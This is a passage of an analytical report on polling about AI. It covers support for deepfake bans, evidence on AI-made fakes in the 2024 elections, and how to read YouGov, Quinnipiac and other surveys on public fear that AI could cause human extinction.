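Support for a ban was higher for sexual deepfakes. AIPI polled 975 voters on 26 and 27 January, while the fake images of Taylor Swift were in the news. AIPI's *84% of Americans Supporting Making Non-Consensual AI-Generated Porn Illegal* reports that 84% supported a law against non-consensual AI-generated porn, 9 points more than wanted to outlaw election deepfakes two weeks later. The difference between the individuals who make it and the companies whose models they use matters a great deal in law, but nearly as many voters would hold the companies liable (87%) as the individuals (91%).

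European figures on support for deepfake bans come mainly from two YouGov polls for Control AI, a group that campaigns for restrictions on AI. YouGov did the fieldwork in October and November 2023, though the polls are sometimes cited alongside those from 2024. In Control AI's *Poll Results*, support for a ban on non-consensual deepfakes was 86% in the United Kingdom, 82% in Spain, 77% in France and 74% in Italy. "Non-consensual" suggests a victim, so the results are limited evidence of opinion on political deepfakes in particular. Control AI lists 1,136 German respondents in the sample but gives no German result on that page.

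### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes can also help a guilty politician dismiss a real recording as AI-made, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend."

In its March poll on dual-use models, AIPI also described damaging recordings whose subjects denied that they were real. It asked people whether they would be more likely to believe that each was real or that AI had produced it:

| Recording | AI-made | Real |
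|---|---|---|
| Audio of Joe Biden accepting a bribe | 65% | 35% |
| Audio of Donald Trump accepting a bribe | 58% | 42% |
| Audio of a little-known moderate politician accepting a bribe | 62% | 38% |
| Video of Taylor Swift calling her fans "gullible idiots" | 76% | 24% |

In its release, AIPI presented this question as a test of whether people believe deepfakes even when told they are not real. But its description of the question does not make clear whether the recordings were genuine. If they were, 65% of voters would wrongly clear Biden and 58% Trump.

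These percentages do not measure the liar's dividend. Some people would have believed a politician's denial before AI existed, and others would doubt any recording they had only read about in a survey. The question also forced a choice, so respondents could not say they would wait and see. To isolate the effect of blaming AI, a pollster would have to describe the same scandal to randomly assigned groups and vary the denial. Simon and Altay found limited evidence from such research that falsely calling a recording fake can help a politician. They doubt that AI adds much to ordinary lying, because partisans already accept weak excuses from their own side.

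Experiments suggest that warnings about fakes can make people doubt true reports. Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *(Generative) AI and Disinformation*, describe one in which Canadian adults watched a short video on how people can make political disinformation with AI. Afterwards they found both disinformation and real news less credible. In a Dutch experiment, negative news articles about AI disinformation lowered trust in journalism.

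### A panel during the European campaign

For *Generative AI Generating Concerns*, Farooq, van den Hoogen and colleagues (2025) surveyed a panel of 2,929 people in the Netherlands, Germany and Poland in three waves over the course of the 2024 European Parliament election. A panel survey returns to the same people, whereas most polls question different people each time. They asked about concern over AI, encounters with AI-made content and the fairness of the election.

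People who reported seeing more AI-made election content were more concerned about the threat to democracy. Those who reported seeing more AI content in general tended to have a better opinion of the election's integrity and to be more satisfied with democracy in the EU, while exposure to AI disinformation had a modest negative effect on both. Reports of AI disinformation peaked just before the vote, which Farooq and colleagues take as a sign that those who spread it timed it strategically.

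The peak may also reflect voters becoming more suspicious of what they saw, since press warnings and arguments between parties tend to increase as an election approaches. The researchers measured what people believed they had seen, and people are bad at recognising AI content. The link between reported exposure and concern may also run both ways, because worried people look harder for fakes.

Farooq, van Hoof and de Vreese surveyed 2,894 people in the same countries after the election. Respondents often reported seeing AI-made text, but AI-made video worried them more. They were also willing to accept politicians using AI disinformation on important issues when it matched what they already believed.

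### What AI fakes did in the 2024 elections

Researchers found AI-made content in most of the 2024 elections but little sign that it changed any result. How much they found depended on what they counted. Farooq and de Vreese cite an analysis that found AI-made election content in 80% of the 50 countries that held national elections in 2024. TechInformed reported that by May 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, had found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023. The first count would presumably include a candidate's AI-made campaign picture, but not the second.

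Counts for France also vary. The campaign group AI Forensics found 51 AI-made images circulating there in May and June, most of them linked to two far-right parties. Researchers working with DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, identified 14 AI cases from 482 news articles published between January and mid-July. The Turing Institute counted only disinformation and deepfakes that went viral, and found 11 cases in the French and EU elections combined and 16 in the UK general election (IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024)).

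Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón drew on researchers in eight countries and found no widespread use of AI in the European Parliament elections. Most of the AI content they found was synthetic images. Far-right parties in France, Germany and Italy regularly used such images without labels, although the parties had signed a code promising to label them. The Brandt School Bulletin's *Why the AI Election Panic Is Missing the Real Threat* cites an audit in which AI-made content made up about 1.1% of verified misinformation in these elections.

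The Turing Institute found "far higher", though still moderate, volumes of viral AI disinformation in the US campaign than in earlier elections, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. DIGIT reported that the institute found no measurable effect on the result. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, cite a count in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down video, appeared seven times as often as AI-made content in the US election. They also examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For each of the other 39, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.

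Several things kept the effect small. Changing votes is hard by any method. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, says that people who viewed deepfakes often already agreed with them. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers and political consultants kept their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, because deception carried legal and reputational risks.

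These findings are strong evidence against the expectation that AI would decide the election, but much weaker evidence against the worry about deepfakes. Researchers can only count the fakes they detect, and Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón say that the true level of use is unknown because even the platforms struggle to identify AI content. A count of viral cases also cannot show how people would have voted without them.

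Fakes also did harm unrelated to the election result. Stockwell describes sexual deepfakes of female politicians in Britain, some of whom said the clips distressed them, and also reports that some voters could no longer tell whether election material was authentic. One real British candidate received online abuse after a rumour spread that he was AI-generated. Stockwell blames exaggerated talk of AI threats for encouraging such theories.

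Public alarm may also have helped keep the number of fakes down. The New Hampshire call reached up to 25,000 voters, according to Carr and Köhler's *AI-pocalypse*, but it was quickly exposed, and the FCC fined the man behind it $6 million. If legal and reputational risks did deter other creators, as *Generative Propaganda* concludes, then there were few deceptive fakes partly because people took the danger seriously, though nobody can say how much this contributed.

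In a Rutgers University survey of 4,767 Americans in December 2024, after the election, 58% were concerned about AI's effect on politics, according to FutureCIO's *US survey reveals public concerns around AI adoption*. This is lower than the 80% who had been concerned about deepfakes in February, but it does not show that the experience of 2024 had reassured anyone, because the December question was broader and the campaign was over.

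## Fear of human extinction and the general mood towards AI

Existential concern, the worry that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe, is hard to measure because many people have never thought about it before a pollster asks. The most useful American evidence comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked since 2023 how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In its poll of 1,073 US adult citizens from 14 to 18 March 2024, 15% were very concerned, 24% were somewhat concerned, and 44% were not very or not at all concerned, which leaves about 17% with no opinion.

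### The YouGov series

YouGov first asked the question in early April 2023, shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a six-month pause in some AI development. It asked again within days, in a smaller poll with different questions leading up to it. These are the results since then:

| Date of poll | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% | – |
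| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 citizens | 46% | ±3 |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% | – |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 citizens | 39% | ±4 |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 citizens | 36% | ±4 |
| March 2025 | – | 37% | – |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 citizens | 43% | ±4 |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 citizens | 45% | ±3.8 |

The margin for a change between two polls combines their separate margins:

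margin of the difference = √(m₁² + m₂²)

For the second poll of April 2023 and the one in March 2024 this gives √(3² + 4²), or 5 points. Concern fell by 7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The same sum for other pairs of polls gives:

| Change | Points | Margin of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to March 2024 (46% to 39%) | 7 | 5.0 |
| November 2023 to March 2024 (43% to 39%) | 4 | 4.6 |
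| March to December 2024 (39% to 36%) | 3 | 5.7 |
| March to June 2025 (37% to 43%) | 6 | 5.7 |
| March 2024 to April 2026 (39% to 45%) | 6 | 5.5 |
| December 2024 to April 2026 (36% to 45%) | 9 | 5.5 |

The margin of error for November 2023 is 2.2 points, calculated with the simple formula, which ignores weighting. The margin for March 2025 assumes the poll was the usual size.

YouGov (2025) reported the change from 37% to 43% as an increase in concern. That change only just exceeds the margin of error, and the unrounded change could fall below it. Pooling the polls gives firmer evidence, since the three from March 2024 to March 2025 average 37% and the two since then average 44%, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points on the difference. So concern dipped and then recovered, and by spring 2026 it was roughly back to its April 2023 level.

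The early part of the dip in concern mostly reflects a rise in the share of people who were unsure. In November 2023, YouGov (2023) found 43% concerned, 47% not concerned and 11% unsure. By March 2024, the concerned and unconcerned shares had both fallen, and the unsure share had grown to about 17%. Among people who gave an opinion, the concerned share barely changed, from 48% in November to 47% in March. It was 54% in the newest poll, by YouGov (2026).

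YouGov's description of its sampling also changed. In April 2023 and March 2024, it said that it matched panel members to a target list, but it did not mention this from December 2024 onwards. This matters less than it might have, because the fall from 46% to 39% came before the change and the rise from 36% to 45% came after it.

The recovery in concern is not explained by more people expecting AI to outsmart them, either. In both March 2024 and April 2026, 44% thought AI was likely to become more intelligent than people eventually. The share who thought it already was fell from 14% to 10%, despite two years of rapid progress.

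Politics may be part of the explanation. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a poll that month, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks in general very serious. In AIPI's May 2024 poll, Republicans supported stopping or significantly slowing AI much more than Democrats did. The questions differ, but Democrats seem to have replaced Republicans as the more concerned party.

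### What "concerned" measures

One objection to YouGov's question is that "concerned" can reflect either how likely people think extinction is or how bad they think it would be. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly not kill everyone could still answer "very concerned" because the end of humanity would be so terrible.

YouGov redesigned its second poll of April 2023 after criticism of the first, which had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" in a question before the one about concern. It dropped that wording, asked about eight other possible causes of extinction as well as AI, and asked how likely each was before asking about concern. It did not ask the 10% who said AI could not possibly end the human race how concerned they were. The share concerned about extinction from AI was still 46%, and 44% called it at least somewhat likely.

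The number of respondents concerned about extinction was nearly equal to the number who thought it likely. If "concerned" mostly meant "that would be awful", far more people should have been concerned. However, the poll asked about likelihood first, which may have encouraged people to keep their two answers consistent. Respondents could tell the two ideas apart in other cases. For example, 62% thought an act of God was likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it.

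I think the more damaging result is another one from the same poll.

YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, without naming a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it later asked about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 66% were concerned. At least 23% of the sample therefore answered inconsistently, since anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end the human race should also be worried about its ending. Naming a cause evidently makes people more worried, or more willing to say so.

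Here is how AI compared with the other causes:

| Possible cause of extinction | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

One in ten respondents were concerned about all nine threats. A quarter said they were concerned about aliens wiping out humanity, so some of the 46% who said the same about AI must have been willing to worry about whatever the pollster mentioned. But concern about AI was 21 points higher than concern about aliens and 9 points higher than concern about asteroids, so people were not simply giving the same answer each time.

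In early 2026, YouGov asked the question about "a technology" instead of AI, and 41% were concerned. That spring, 45% were concerned about AI. Since AI is a technology, the first figure should be at least as high as the second, but the gap is small enough to be chance. Either most people who worry about technology ending humanity already have AI in mind, or many would answer much the same way about any powerful technology.

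The use of an online panel may also overstate the figure slightly. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. People who join online panels probably use these tools more than the average adult. If a sample had 10 percentage points too many frequent users and 10 points too few people who never used AI, it would overstate concern by 2.6 points (0.10 × 26).

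### Later questions about likelihood and threat

Questions about likelihood have produced very different answers. A Yahoo/YouGov poll interviewed 1,770 US adults from 23 to 27 October 2025. Android Central (2025) reported it under the headline claim that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. Yet 61% of respondents thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. If a majority gave the first answer, at least 11% gave both. The two answers are compatible, since a machine need not be cleverer than people to kill them, but the overlap suggests that many respondents judged each statement by itself, without a settled forecast. "One day" also makes it easy to agree, because it sets no deadline.

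*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a much lower figure from a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

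Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two issues. It would be harsh to say that the others who thought extinction likely don't care. They may rank prices or health care higher because those affect them now, or because they see nothing a politician could do about extinction. But someone who really expected AI to kill their family would surely put it near the top of the list, so most of the 27% can't have held the belief in that way.

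The highest figure comes from a question about the threat future AI systems could pose to human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 38% of US adults were very concerned about this threat and 35% were somewhat concerned. The total of 73% is 28 points above YouGov's result from the spring.

Some of that gap comes from people without an opinion, who made up about 2% of Quinnipiac's sample and 18% of YouGov's. Leaving them out narrows the gap to about 20 points (74% against 54%). The wording probably accounts for much of the rest. Quinnipiac's statement that a system "could potentially threaten" survival is hard to deny, since the system need not succeed, whereas YouGov asked about AI actually causing the end of the human race. Opinion may also have moved, because Quinnipiac polled after public warnings about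 rogue AI agents. Pollsters would have to put both questions to the same sample to separate the effects of wording and news.

Quinnipiac also found that 52% of people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. Much of the concern about human survival among the 73% who expressed it may therefore be fear of what other people will do with AI. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. So at least 43% of adults were concerned about human survival but did not choose a halt.

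Two weeks earlier, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) had reported another high figure. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently on the same poll, reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. When "moderate" is the middle option, it is an easy choice for people who are unsure, and a "moderate" risk of human extinction could mean almost any probability.

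### AIPI on powerful AI and unknown threats

AIPI asked about the subject less directly in 2024. In March, 59% of its respondents called AI uniquely powerful, and they wanted more caution than the other respondents did. Both enthusiasts and worried people could agree with that description, so the link with caution is more informative. It suggests that many who called AI uniquely powerful meant this partly as a warning, though people who were already alarmed may have been more inclined to pick the stronger description.

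When AIPI asked on 3 May what regulation should target, 53% chose dangerous but unknown threats, 19% chose weaker but known ones, and 28% chose neither. The result appears to support preparing for the catastrophes that AIPI itself worries about, but it doesn't show whether voters want rules against threats because nobody has yet identified them. The unknown threats were also the more dangerous ones, and most people will pick a dangerous threat over a weaker one. To separate the two, AIPI would have had to describe the known and unknown threats as equally dangerous.

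### Society and one's own life

YouGov's questions about the effects of AI do not mention catastrophe. In its poll of 14 to 18 March 2024, 42% expected the effects on society to be negative and 27% expected them to be positive. YouGov (2024) polled 1,145 other citizens from 18 to 21 March, of whom 44% expected negative effects and 29% positive ones. This close agreement suggests that the method is reliable, although the two polls differed more on AI use, with 44% of the first sample saying they used AI tools, compared with about half of the second.

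The mood has changed considerably since. At the end of 2024, YouGov found that 34% of the public expected AI to have negative effects on society and 35% expected positive ones. The negative share rose to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June, and was 46% in April 2026. The 13-point rise by June 2025, over about seven months, is far beyond the margin of error. Concern about extinction was also at its lowest in December 2024 and rose over the same months, so answers to the extinction question probably reflect the general mood towards AI to some extent.

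The two questions still measure different things, since older people were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society but less worried that it would cause human extinction. In December 2024, 48% of people aged 65 and over expected AI to harm society, compared with 31% of younger adults. In April 2023, 30% of those 65 and over were concerned about extinction from AI, compared with 60% of adults under 30. Young adults were more worried about human extinction from all causes combined, which explains part of that gap.

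People were also less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society. In mid-March 2024, 27% expected AI to affect their own lives negatively, compared with 42% who expected a negative effect on society, and 25% expected a positive effect on their own lives. This fits Second Raven's later finding that people who judged AI by its usefulness to them viewed it more favorably. Most people experience AI's effects on their own lives directly but learn about its effects on society mainly from the news.

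### Excited and nervous at once

The Ipsos AI Monitor 2024 found that, on average across 32 countries, 53% of people said products and services using AI made them excited and 50% said they made them nervous. The shares add up to more than 100% because Ipsos asked people to agree or disagree with each statement separately. At least 3% must have agreed with both, and the true overlap is probably much larger, since it is normal to be excited and nervous about the same thing.

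Answers also varied widely between countries. In China, 83% of respondents agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Ipsos gives each country equal weight regardless of population, and in some poorer countries its online samples are more urban and better educated than the public. The 53% average therefore does not represent opinion worldwide or in the United States and Europe, where enthusiasm was generally weaker.

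### Europeans on AI at work

Special Eurobarometer 554, which the European Commission published in February 2025, reports a much more positive mood towards AI in Europe. Interviewers spoke to 26,415 people across the EU between 25 April and 22 May 2024. Of these, 62% had a positive view of robots and AI at work, and 84% thought such technologies needed careful management. These figures mean that at least 46% held both views, so most people with a positive view also wanted careful management.

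Both questions made agreement easy. "Robots and AI" covers factory welding arms as well as chatbots, and Europeans have lived with factory robots for decades. Respondents could endorse "careful management" without giving anything up, and hardly anyone would oppose it. The 84% is evidence that Europeans wanted some limits on employers, but it is weak evidence of which rules they would accept if those rules made their firm less competitive.

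The contrast with the extinction polls comes partly from comparing Europeans with Americans, but mostly from what the questions make people think about. Respondents asked about work can picture tools they already see, and weigh benefits such as less drudgery against the risk to jobs. A question about human extinction mentions one enormous harm and no benefit, and respondents have to imagine how it might happen. The same person can welcome software that writes up the minutes of a meeting and fear what later AI systems might do.

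In YouGov's March 2024 poll of Americans, 39% were concerned that AI would end the human race, while 31% said it was making their own lives easier and only 13% said it was making them harder. In April 2023, frequent users of AI were the most concerned about extinction.
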